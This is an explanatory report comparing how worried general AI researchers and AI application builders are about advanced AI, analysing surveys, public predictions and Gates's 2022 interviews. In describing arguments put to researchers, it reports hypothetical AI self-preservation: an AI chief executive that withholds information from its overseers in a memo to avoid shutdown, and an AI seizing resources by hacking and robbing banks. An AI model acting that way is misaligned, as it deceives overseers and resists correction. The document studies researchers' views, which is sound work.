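# Worry about advanced AI among general AI researchers and application builders

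## The two groups and what counts as worry

A common claim is that people who research general artificial intelligence (AI) worry more about advanced AI than people who build AI applications. General AI researchers try to produce systems that can do many kinds of intellectual work. Application builders put existing systems to use, for example in a hospital or a bank. Surveys, interviews and public letters all provide evidence about the claim, but few of them compare the two groups directly, and what they measure as worry varies.

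"The coming wave" is a common name for the more capable AI that developers expect over the next few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The phrase is also the title of a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, who cofounded the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar, but the book uses it more broadly. In the extract published as Porchlight Books' *The Coming Wave* (2024), the wave consists of AI and synthetic biology, and the book's publisher, Penguin, places it in the next decade.

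### Who belongs to which group

A general AI researcher is someone whose research aims at broadly capable systems, or the methods behind them, rather than a single use. An application builder is someone who applies existing AI methods or models to a product, a firm's task or another science. For example, a programmer who adds a chatbot to an insurer's website and a chemist who uses a model to screen molecules are both application builders.

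Safety researchers study and reduce risks from AI. They often work on the same models as general AI researchers, but concern about risk is part of their job. Including them among general AI researchers would raise that group's average worry for a reason that has little to do with general research, so they should be counted separately wherever the data allow it.

Some people are borderline cases. A theorist who proves how much data a learning algorithm needs is a general AI researcher by this definition, because she has no product in mind and her results apply to general systems. Yet she may never have trained a large model, and she may think about the future of AI no more often than an application builder does. A computer vision researcher at a hospital has the title and publishes papers, but he is an application builder if he adapts a known image model to find tumours in scans. If he invents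 a training method that works on images of any kind, he has moved towards general research, even though he works for a hospital.

The hardest case to classify is an engineer at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Suppose she fine-tunes models, which means training an already trained model further on chosen examples. Her work is general research if the goal is better reasoning across all subjects, application building if the model is for one insurer's claim forms, and safety research if the model is learning to refuse requests for help with weapons. She might do all three in the same month.

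### Why the employer is a poor substitute

Most surveys record none of this, only whether a person works in academia or industry, and readers then treat academics as the researchers and industry staff as the builders. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) was meant to compare safety researchers, AI researchers and AI engineers, but its question about current work offered "Industry engineer or researcher" as a single answer. Somebody who designs a frontier model and somebody who maintains a shop's recommendation system would both tick it. Universities are just as mixed. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had written AI preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review). Of those who answered, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the respondents included people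 whose work is highly theoretical and others who focus on uses of particular AI systems.

A little algebra shows how much this mixing can hide. Let *a* be the share of general AI researchers among the academics in a survey and *i* their share among the industry staff, and let everybody else be an application builder. Suppose also that the employer itself has no effect on worry. Then:

gap between academia and industry = (*a* − *i*) × (gap between researchers and builders)

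If 50% of general AI researchers and 30% of builders are worried, the gap between them is 20 points. But if general AI researchers make up 60% of the academics and 50% of the industry staff, with builders making up the rest, then 42% of the academics and 40% of the industry staff are worried. Most surveys could not detect that two-point difference. If the industry sample comes largely from frontier AI companies, it may contain a larger share of general AI researchers than the academic sample does, and industry staff would then be the more worried group. A survey comparing academia with industry is therefore weak evidence about whether general AI researchers worry more than builders, whether or not it finds a difference.

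### AGI, HLMI, alignment and existential risk

Four terms recur in the questions that researchers answer. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The details of that definition are unsettled. O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined in their questions, while Field told his respondents that it meant AI better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A system could meet Field's definition and still be bad at other intellectual work, such as managing a team.

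High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the term used in surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey tells respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. HLMI is a higher bar than AGI because it covers every task and requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so a person can consistently give an earlier date for AGI than for HLMI.

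Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, but some definitions are broader. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, described "value alignment" as AI that is safe, trustworthy and in line with human values. A system that helps a fraudster as instructed would meet the first definition but not the second.

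Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Possible causes include a misaligned AI system and a person who uses a well-behaved one to design a virus.

### Four measures of worry

The first measure is a person's timeline, the estimate of when AGI or HLMI will arrive. An early date is not a reliable sign of worry, because people who are delighted about AGI also give early dates. Readers often take it as one because it leaves less time to prepare. In *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, Grace (2017) suggested a reason for the confusion, based on what she called a weak impression. She thought AI researchers tend to believe nobody should worry about a thing decades before it is likely to happen, and so they suppose that worried people must expect dangerous AI soon. Dates also depend on how the question is worded.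 In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the even-odds date for HLMI was 17 or 34 years away depending on whether people supplied the years or the probabilities.

The second is the probability a person gives to extreme harm, which people in the field call "P(doom)". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Grace and colleagues ask three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One covers any route to that outcome, another covers only a human failure to control AI, and the third sets a limit of 100 years. All three combine extinction with disempowerment, and AI Impacts concedes in its *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of a respondent's number refers to literal extinction.

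People also disagree about whether such numbers mean anything. Some critics suspect that respondents type 5% when they mean something minuscule. AI Impacts replies that a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1. That seems right about rounding, but it doesn't answer the deeper objection in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* that most machine learning researchers may hold no settled belief that a probability could express, and will still supply a number when a form requires one. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for forecasts treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of framing the risk.

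A third approach is to present an argument for danger and ask whether people accept it. Grace and colleagues summarised a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They asked whether this points at an important problem, how hard the problem is, and how valuable it is to work on it today. These are separate questions, because a person can accept that a problem is real and still think it can wait. Field instead had people rate their agreement with nine statements, among them that "self-preservation and control drives" will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement of this kind shows what a person finds plausible, but not how likely they think it is or when they expect it to happen.

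The last measure is the concern a person names first. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" This avoids suggesting an answer, but it ranks concerns without measuring their strength. Someone who greatly fears extinction may still write about job losses because those feel closer. Grace and colleagues instead had people rate eleven scenarios from "no concern" to "extreme concern", so a respondent could mark several as extreme. Even then, as they acknowledge, a high rating may mean that a scenario is likely, or that it would be terrible if it happened.

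### One respondent on every measure

A hypothetical machine learning researcher fills in all these questionnaires in 2026. She expects AGI by 2035 and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5%. She thinks Russell's argument points to an important problem. When asked for her greatest worry, she writes "misinformation". She opposes any slowdown of AI development.

Her timeline makes her look worried, since 2035 is only nine years away. Her probability of 5% is harder to classify. It is an enormous risk by ordinary standards, and an engineer would close a bridge with those odds of collapse. But it was also the median answer to the broadest extinction question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, so she is average among her peers. A headline about researchers who give "at least 5%" would include her, but one with a threshold of "at least 10%" would not. She counts as worried on the argument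 but not on the open question, at least about extinction, because the coders would file her answer under misinformation.

Her view on a slowdown combines beliefs about risk with beliefs about benefits and about what other people will do, so it is not one of the four measures, although people often read it as one. She may oppose a slowdown because she thinks the danger is small. She may also think the danger is serious but expect less careful developers to carry on while the careful ones stop, or she may want new medicines sooner.

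An application builder might expect AGI in 2060, give extinction a 10% chance and name job losses first. She is more worried than he is if worry is measured by timeline, but less worried if it is measured by the probability of extinction. Neither names existential risk first. Any claim that one group worries more therefore needs to specify the measure.

### Who answers the surveys

Even a well-chosen measure only describes the people who replied, and in the main surveys of researchers most people did not.

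| Survey | Whom the authors invited | Invitations | Answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Authors at six AI publication venues | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Field, published 2025 | Mostly conference authors, plus doctoral students and safety fellows | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |

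O'Donovan and colleagues report a 7.6% response rate for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The figures are consistent because about 7.6% of the people invited started the survey and 4.3% ended up in the analysis.

A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but it leaves a lot of room for them to differ. If 15% of those invited reply and 40% of them express strong concern, the true share could be anywhere from 6%, if everyone who stayed silent is unconcerned, to 91%, if they are all concerned. Neither extreme is believable, but much milder differences can make two equally worried groups appear to differ. If 30% of researchers and 30% of builders are worried, and worried builders are twice as likely to reply as unworried ones, while worry doesn't affect whether researchers reply, the survey would find 46% of builders worried and 30% of researchers.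 A difference that comes from who joins, stays or answers is called a selection effect.

Opinion does affect who answers, at least sometimes. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part because he objected to how they framed the risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). AI Impacts argues that such refusals are rare. Its invitation did not mention risk, it paid people $50, and 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end. Its best evidence comes from people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, and so had little reason to take part out of conviction. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, which makes it unlikely that a motivated minority produced the overall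 median but does not show that researchers and builders reply at equal rates.

There is some evidence that industry researchers answer these surveys less often than academics. Grace and colleagues checked a sample of non-respondents and found that industry staff were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Zhang and colleagues also heard disproportionately from academics. They add that a sample of conference authors may underweight "product-focused industry researchers", who publish there less often. This is probably the larger problem for the claim, because builders who never publish are never invited, and the response rate doesn't account for them.

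A self-selected sample can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard University a close copy of the AI Impacts extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. Much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend, though the wording and date also differed slightly.

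Small subgroups also make comparisons less certain. The Field survey had 73 academics, 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. With 18 people, one changed answer moves a percentage by more than five points. If the 18 were a random sample and about half of them agreed with a statement, the 95% margin of error would be about 23 points either way, and the gap between academics and industry staff would have to reach roughly 26 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is greater. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had close to a thousand respondents outside universities and research organisations, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four points. But that group combines firms with the public sector, and for every author in the data,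 about 22 others were invited but are missing.

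## Early forecasts by AGI researchers and by other AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists by the British AI researcher Donald Michie. About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines taking over human affairs called it negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Comparisons between AGI researchers and other AI researchers came about four decades later.

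At that time, AGI was the label of a small community. Müller (2014), in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, wrote that nearly all AI work was on specialised technology, and that the AGI community wanted to return to the field's original vision of general intelligence. Members of this community were general AI researchers, but so were some of the other AI researchers in the comparison group, because they developed methods that work across many uses. Comparing these two groups is therefore only a rough substitute for comparing general AI researchers with application builders.

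### Public predictions, sorted by group

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They collected 257, going back to the 1950s. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that 95 of these gave a date for human-level AI, and that experts' dates were much like non-experts'.

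AI Impacts then edited the collection (*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*). It removed duplicates, survey results recorded as individual forecasts, and repeat forecasts by the same person within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, bringing the total to 65. It sorted the forecasters into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and others. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, calls this sorting "quick and imprecise". It relied mostly on one colleague's knowledge of the fields, plus some online searching. The colleague didn't think he had looked at the dates while sorting people, but he probably knew some of them already, and they may have influenced whom he counted as an AGI researcher.

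For predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these medians:

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

There are too few futurists and others to conclude much about them. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is 18 years, and about 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier year than the median AI researcher. The most optimistic forecasts in the two groups differed by only about five years, while the least optimistic differed by 60 or more.

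For each person, AI Impacts recorded the first year by which they seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. Most people had not mentioned probabilities, so AI Impacts had to interpret what they said. If a person wrote that AI would arrive "in about 2045", the dataset records 2045. If a person said AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, it records 3000, even if they expect AI this century. If an interviewer asked whether AI will exist in 2060 and somebody who expects it by 2020 said yes, it records 2060. The recorded years are therefore upper limits, and a group can look pessimistic because interviewers asked its members about distant dates.

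The predictions were also made over a period of at least twelve years. People before and after 2000 tended to predict human-level AI a similar number of years ahead, so someone speaking in 2001 would typically name an earlier year than an equally optimistic person in 2011. If the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier on average, that explains part of the gap, but AI Impacts had not checked whether they did.

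Another problem is that people may choose to predict in public because they have something exciting to say. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the dates predicted in the surveys were roughly a decade later.

Both problems are probably smaller than they look for the two research groups, because most of their recent predictions seem to come from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted with AI experts in about 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, the dataset includes ten AGI researchers and thirteen other AI researchers from that series, which would be 23 of the 29. They answered the same question at about the same time. AI Impacts found a median of 2031 for the AGI researchers Kruel interviewed and 2062 for the other AI researchers, an even wider gap. The difference therefore looks real, at least among the people Kruel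 chose to interview, though it may partly reflect optimists choosing to work on AGI.

### Four groups in one survey

Those forecast dates don't measure fear, but Müller and Bostrom asked about harm as well as timing. They put the same questions to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013. The first had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would advance easily. The second had just attended AGI conferences in Oxford. The third was made up of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

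The survey defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than AI Impacts' later definition. The last three columns give the median year by which each group saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
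| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. This gap is smaller than the one in the public predictions, and there is no gap in the dates for a 10% chance. The median for all respondents was also 2040, partly because AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers. For comparison, AI Impacts lists medians of 2060 and 2047 from its 2022 and 2023 surveys of conference authors.

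Müller and Bostrom then told people to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst option was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the average answers, which do not always add up to 100 because of rounding:

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
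| Philosophy and theory of AI | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |

By this measure, the AGI group was more worried. It gave existential catastrophe three times the probability that the most cited authors did, and four times the probability that the Greek researchers did. Compared with the most cited authors, AGI attendees put 16 percentage points more on existential catastrophe and 8 more on an extremely good outcome, with less on the milder outcomes. The Greek researchers gave an extremely good outcome slightly more probability than the AGI group did. AGI attendees still thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one, by 53% to 36%.

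Earlier dates do not explain this difference by themselves. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would arrive, so someone who expected it in 2040 could give the same answer as someone who expected it in 2100. The philosophy and theory group had almost the same median year as the most cited authors, yet it gave catastrophe more than twice the probability. Expectations about what would follow HLMI may matter more. The median AGI attendee saw a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, compared with a median of 50% among the most cited authors. But the philosophy and theory group's median was only 60%, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

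Müller and Bostrom describe the split as one between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which is odd because they also report that the vast majority of AGI attendees did technical work. The two more worried groups were also both connected to the people running the survey. Müller had organised the Thessaloniki conference. He and Bostrom had also organised an event on the impacts and risks of AGI, held jointly with the main AGI conference in Oxford, and Müller reports that the vast majority of people at the main conference attended it. Steve Omohundro, a keynote speaker at the impacts event, argues in the resulting journal volume that an AI with no goal except winning at chess could end up breaking into computers and robbing banks to get resources. The survey went out about ten days after the conference. Some of the AGI group's 24% may therefore be an exposure effect, meaning a change in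 belief caused by meeting an argument or working with a system, but nobody can tell how much without answers from before the event.

Non-response is a less convincing explanation for the gap. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker in Thessaloniki, refused to take part because he considered talk of imminent superintelligence misguided. Others who refused for that reason would presumably have given catastrophe a low probability. If the AGI attendees who didn't reply resembled those who did, the 71 of the 100 most cited authors who didn't reply would need to have averaged about 30% to close the gap, nearly four times the figure from the 29 who did.

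The 16-point difference is also unlikely to be due to chance. Müller and Bostrom don't report how widely these answers varied, but if the standard deviation was about 25 percentage points in each group, samples of this size would differ by that much less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference. However, the figures are averages, so a minority who were nearly certain of catastrophe could account for much of the AGI group's 24%.

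### Earlier polls at AGI conferences

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of people at an AGI conference held in Washington in March 2009. Of the 21 respondents, 17 were doing AI research. The survey asked when AI would pass the Turing test, which means holding a conversation well enough to pass as human. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median year was 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

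Researchers outside the AGI community were much more sceptical in this period. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom report that 41% said more than 50 years and 41% said never. Simulating every aspect of intelligence is harder than holding a conversation, so the wording of the questions partly explains the contrast with the AGI researchers.

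The 2009 survey also asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the United States military or a for-profit company. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine summary of the results, reports that four people gave more than 60% in every case. Even if everyone else had answered zero, the average would have exceeded 11%. Some respondents feared AGI itself, while others worried more about the people who would control it. The survey had no comparison group, and a "negative-to-humanity outcome" can fall well short of existential catastrophe, so the results show only that some AGI researchers were seriously worried.

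In *AGI-11 survey*, Mills reports on a poll of 60 people who attended the 2011 AGI conference. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030, and about 85% agreed it would be "a net positive event for humankind". The poll offered only "true" and "false" as answers, so it could not record how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. The Oxford group a year later gave catastrophe a 24% chance on average but thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so someone with that view could reasonably have answered "true".

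### Whether early dates indicate worry

Kruel's interviews show that people can expect human-level AI soon without fearing it much. Among the twenty interviewees who gave full answers about timing, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035. Kruel also asked how likely human extinction would be if somebody built a self-modifying AGI that nobody had proved safe. Most interviewees appear to have found extinction implausible, according to AI Impacts. Brandon Rohrer put it below 1%, and Pat Hayes answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought their survival would depend on whether their "robot masters" kept some of them around. AI Impacts does not separate these answers by group, so we cannot tell whether the AGI researchers were more afraid than the other interviewees.

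*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence. Respondents who gave later dates for a 10% chance of human-level AI tended to give more weight to neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8. Those who gave earlier dates tended to expect large effects, good or bad, and many respondents gave high probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The 18-year gap in the public predictions could therefore mean that AGI researchers were more frightened than their colleagues or only more hopeful.

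Sandberg and Bostrom also found no significant differences between fields of work in the outcomes people expected, but their groups were too small to rule out large differences. The groups included six philosophers, eight people in AI and robotics, and eight in computer science and engineering. The last group included software engineers, and it is the closest any of these early polls came to reporting the views of application builders separately.

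## Interviews with 97 machine learning researchers in 2022

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates and two colleagues later sorted the interviewees by subfield, which allows a closer comparison of general AI researchers with application builders than the polls at AGI conferences did. The interviews took place about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Gates introduced AGI by talking about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The interviewees' views may have changed a lot since then.

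### Who took part

Gates chose 92 of the 97 from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences. The other five came from outside recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes them as people who had thought an unusual amount about alignment and whose opinions about safety would be particularly useful. Five people could shift a percentage for the whole group by at most about five points, but they could make a large difference to a subfield with eight members.

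The project's web page, *Interviews*, describes the 92 as randomly selected. This applies to the people Gates invited, and Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of them agreed to talk. The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI but didn't mention AI safety. Gates thought friendly, sociable people who had time to spare or wanted the money were more likely to accept. Those traits have no obvious connection with fear of AI, though the money probably appealed more to students than to well-paid engineers.

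The median interviewee was 30 years old, and 38 of the 97 were doctoral students. Of the interviewees, 68% worked at universities, 22% at companies, and 7% at both. Only three were software engineers, so most of the people in the "applications" subfield were probably researchers who applied machine learning to another problem, such as analysing biological data. They count as application builders, but these interviews, too, leave out builders who never submit papers.

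### The two arguments

Gates first asked whether "very general capable systems", perhaps able to replace all current human jobs, would ever exist, and if so, when. Gates then presented two arguments to each interviewee.

The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit, but also to try not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Researchers find it hard to translate wishes like these into mathematics that a system can optimise, and this may still be hard when systems are much more capable.

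The shutdown argument, which Gates called "instrumental incentives", was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and that this is also dangerous. In Gates's example, the AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It needs approval from humans who want a one-page memo, so it writes one that leaves out some of the information. It avoids being shut down because it can't reach its other goals while it is off, not because anyone programmed it to value its own survival.

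People who rejected the alignment argument often expected developers to solve the problem as part of their normal work, or to catch failures in testing before release. Some pointed out that humans have alignment problems too, and others thought that perfect alignment was unnecessary. The most common replies to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design a system's goals that way, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor it. Seventeen interviewees said misuse of AI was a bigger problem than misalignment, so a person could reject both arguments and still be very worried about AI.

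### How an answer became "valid"

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang tagged most of the transcripts and Maheen Shermohammed analysed the results, according to Gates's announcement, *“AI Risk Discussions” website* (2023). Gates helped with the tagging and made occasional corrections, but did not check all of the tags. Gates and Shermohammed call the tagging "somewhat haphazard". The taggers could have known an interviewee's subfield when they interpreted an answer.

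In the comparisons between groups, a person who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) accepted it. But 58 of the 95 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 people called it both valid and invalid. If calling it invalid even once had counted as rejecting it, at most 39% would have counted as accepting it. The same change would have reduced acceptance of the shutdown argument from 60% to at most 44%.

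People often change direction during a long conversation. An interviewee might agree that designers will never specify their goals perfectly, then explain why that isn't dangerous. The alignment argument includes both the imperfect goals and the danger, so a tagger who has to label the answer with one word could reasonably choose agreement or disagreement.

### Subfields under two sets of labels

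Gates's team assigned subfields in two ways. The interview label came from each person's answer when Gates asked what area of AI they worked on. The Google Scholar label came from the interests listed on the person's profile on that site, a search engine for academic work, and from their own website. One person could have several labels of either kind. These are the percentages who accepted each argument, for the main subfields that appear under both systems:

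| Subfield | People, interview label | People, Scholar label | Alignment, interview label | Alignment, Scholar label | Shutdown, interview label | Shutdown, Scholar label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 14 | 19 | 38% | 43% | 50% | 53% |
| Language | 13 | 11 | 43% | 42% | 62% | 55% |
| Deep learning | 10 | 25 | 45% | 65% | 60% | 68% |
| Applications | 23 | 19 | 52% | 58% | 74% | 58% |
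| Theory | 16 | 16 | 56% | 44% | 50% | 56% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16 | 19 | 69% | 70% | 62% | 58% |
| Robotics | 5 | 8 | 80% | 62% | 40% | 50% |
| Safety | 6 | 17 | 83% | 82% | 83% | 71% |

The group sizes are approximate because slightly different numbers of people responded to the two arguments. The safety row mostly covers work on present-day problems such as privacy and fairness. Under the Scholar labels, it also includes interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs. Under the interview labels, interpretability was a separate subfield of eight people, 75% of whom accepted the alignment argument.

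Deep learning, which trains large neural networks for almost any purpose, is probably the closest match in this list for general AI research, and applications the closest for application building. Under the interview labels, 45% of deep learning researchers accepted the alignment argument, compared with 52% of applications researchers. Under the Scholar labels the order reversed, with 65% of deep learning researchers and 58% of applications researchers accepting it. The order also reversed for the shutdown argument, where acceptance among deep learning researchers was 14 points lower under the interview labels and 10 points higher under the Scholar labels.

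Both comparisons use the same opinions and differ only in how the interviewees are labelled. About 15 more people count as deep learning researchers under the Scholar labels than under the interview labels. This could happen if, for example, a researcher who trains neural networks to find tumours in scans talks about cancer when asked to describe her work in a few sentences, and the tagger files her under applications. If her profile lists "deep learning" and "medical imaging", the Scholar labels put her in both groups. The interviews can therefore be used to argue that general researchers worry more or that they worry less, depending on the labels.

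Gates and Shermohammed trusted the Scholar labels more because they thought the information was more regular and the tagger was more experienced by then. They also expected subfields that accepted one argument to accept the other, and the correlation between the two was stronger under the Scholar labels (0.55 compared with 0.43). With only about a dozen subfields, that difference could easily be due to chance. Even if the Scholar labels are better, the seven-point gap between deep learning and applications has a margin of error of about 29 points, and some people belong to both groups.

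A few results depend less on which labels are used. Under both sets, less than half of the computer vision and language researchers accepted the alignment argument, while about 70% of those in reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good results, so a badly chosen reward is a familiar problem in that field. But the gap between reinforcement learning and computer vision is much smaller for the shutdown argument, at 12 points under the interview labels and 5 under the Scholar labels. Safety researchers accepted both arguments at a higher rate than any other group in the table.

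In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2023) calls the field analyses "chaotic" and says they "should not be trusted". Gates still planned to contact more people in reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision. That is a reasonable use of weak evidence when a mistake would only waste a few emails. Establishing a general difference between researchers and builders would take much better evidence.

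### Who expected AGI

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said AGI would happen. Of these, 32% thought it would arrive within 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said more than 200, and 28% gave a very wide range. Some people gave more than one answer, so the figures add up to more than 100%. Thirty people said at some point that it would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date.

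Under the Scholar labels, nobody in applications and data analysis said flatly that AGI would not happen, while computer vision researchers were more likely than others to say so. This doesn't fit the idea that application builders dismiss AGI because they see AI's limits every day. But under the interview labels, the subfields where nobody flatly denied AGI were robotics, neuroscience and cognitive science, and long-term safety. No language researcher under either set of labels put AGI within 50 years, even though Gates had introduced the question with a language model.

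Gates describes the belief that AGI will happen as "approximately a prerequisite" for concern about its risks. Expecting AGI soon predicted concern less well than expecting it at all. Researchers who expected AGI within 50 years were more likely to accept the alignment argument than those who expected it in 50 to 200 years, but so were those who expected it after more than 200 years. These groups were small and their answers varied widely, so the pattern may be due to chance.

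### Employers and universities

Academics and industry researchers were about equally likely to accept both arguments, at 44% for academics and slightly less for industry. Gates concluded that the two groups did not differ much in sympathy, and contrasted this with a reanalysis of the 2022 AI Impacts survey in which industry staff were more worried than academics. Only 28 interviewees had a job in industry, including those who also worked at a university, so a gap of 20 points in either direction could have gone undetected.

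University rank was more closely related to opinion. Academics at better-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a Spearman correlation of −0.37 among 67 people (p = 0.002). This measure compares two orderings on a scale from −1 to 1, and it is negative here because the best university is ranked 1. People who accepted both arguments also tended to have a higher h-index, which rises as a researcher publishes more papers that are often cited.

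If the relationship is real, it counts against the suspicion that only marginal researchers took these arguments seriously in 2022. However, Gates did not correct the p-value for the number of comparisons. There were roughly 360 correlations, between 12 measures of opinion, awareness and later effects and about 30 personal characteristics. If none were real, about 18 would be expected to fall below p = 0.05. The actual count was 17 with the interview labels and 26 with the Scholar labels. If the correlations were also independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one reaching p = 0.002 by luck.

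Rank also correlated, though more weakly, with accepting each argument separately and with believing that AGI will happen. These measures overlap with the combined one, so they don't provide independent confirmation. The correlation with the combined measure also uses rankings of whole universities, though rankings of computer science departments would seem a better guide to an AI researcher's standing. It doesn't show whether general researchers or application builders worry more.

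### Five to six months later

In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees to ask whether the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had led them to do anything new at work. The 11 people left out included the five whom Gates had picked for their views on safety. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect and 12 (15%) reported a new action.

The 95% reply rate is remarkable, and it rules out the possibility that only people whose minds had changed replied. But Gates had no control group, such as similar researchers who had talked for an hour about something else. It is therefore unclear how many people said yes out of politeness to an interviewer they liked, or credited the interview with a change that had other causes. Gates came across as friendly, and *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* suggests that an interviewee's openness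 depends partly on their relationship with the interviewer, apart from the quality of the arguments.

The question also didn't ask in which direction beliefs had changed. Of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument and replied to the email, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else who replied. Some of those sceptics may have accepted the argument later. Others may have found it interesting and become surer that it was wrong, and they would also have reported a lasting effect.

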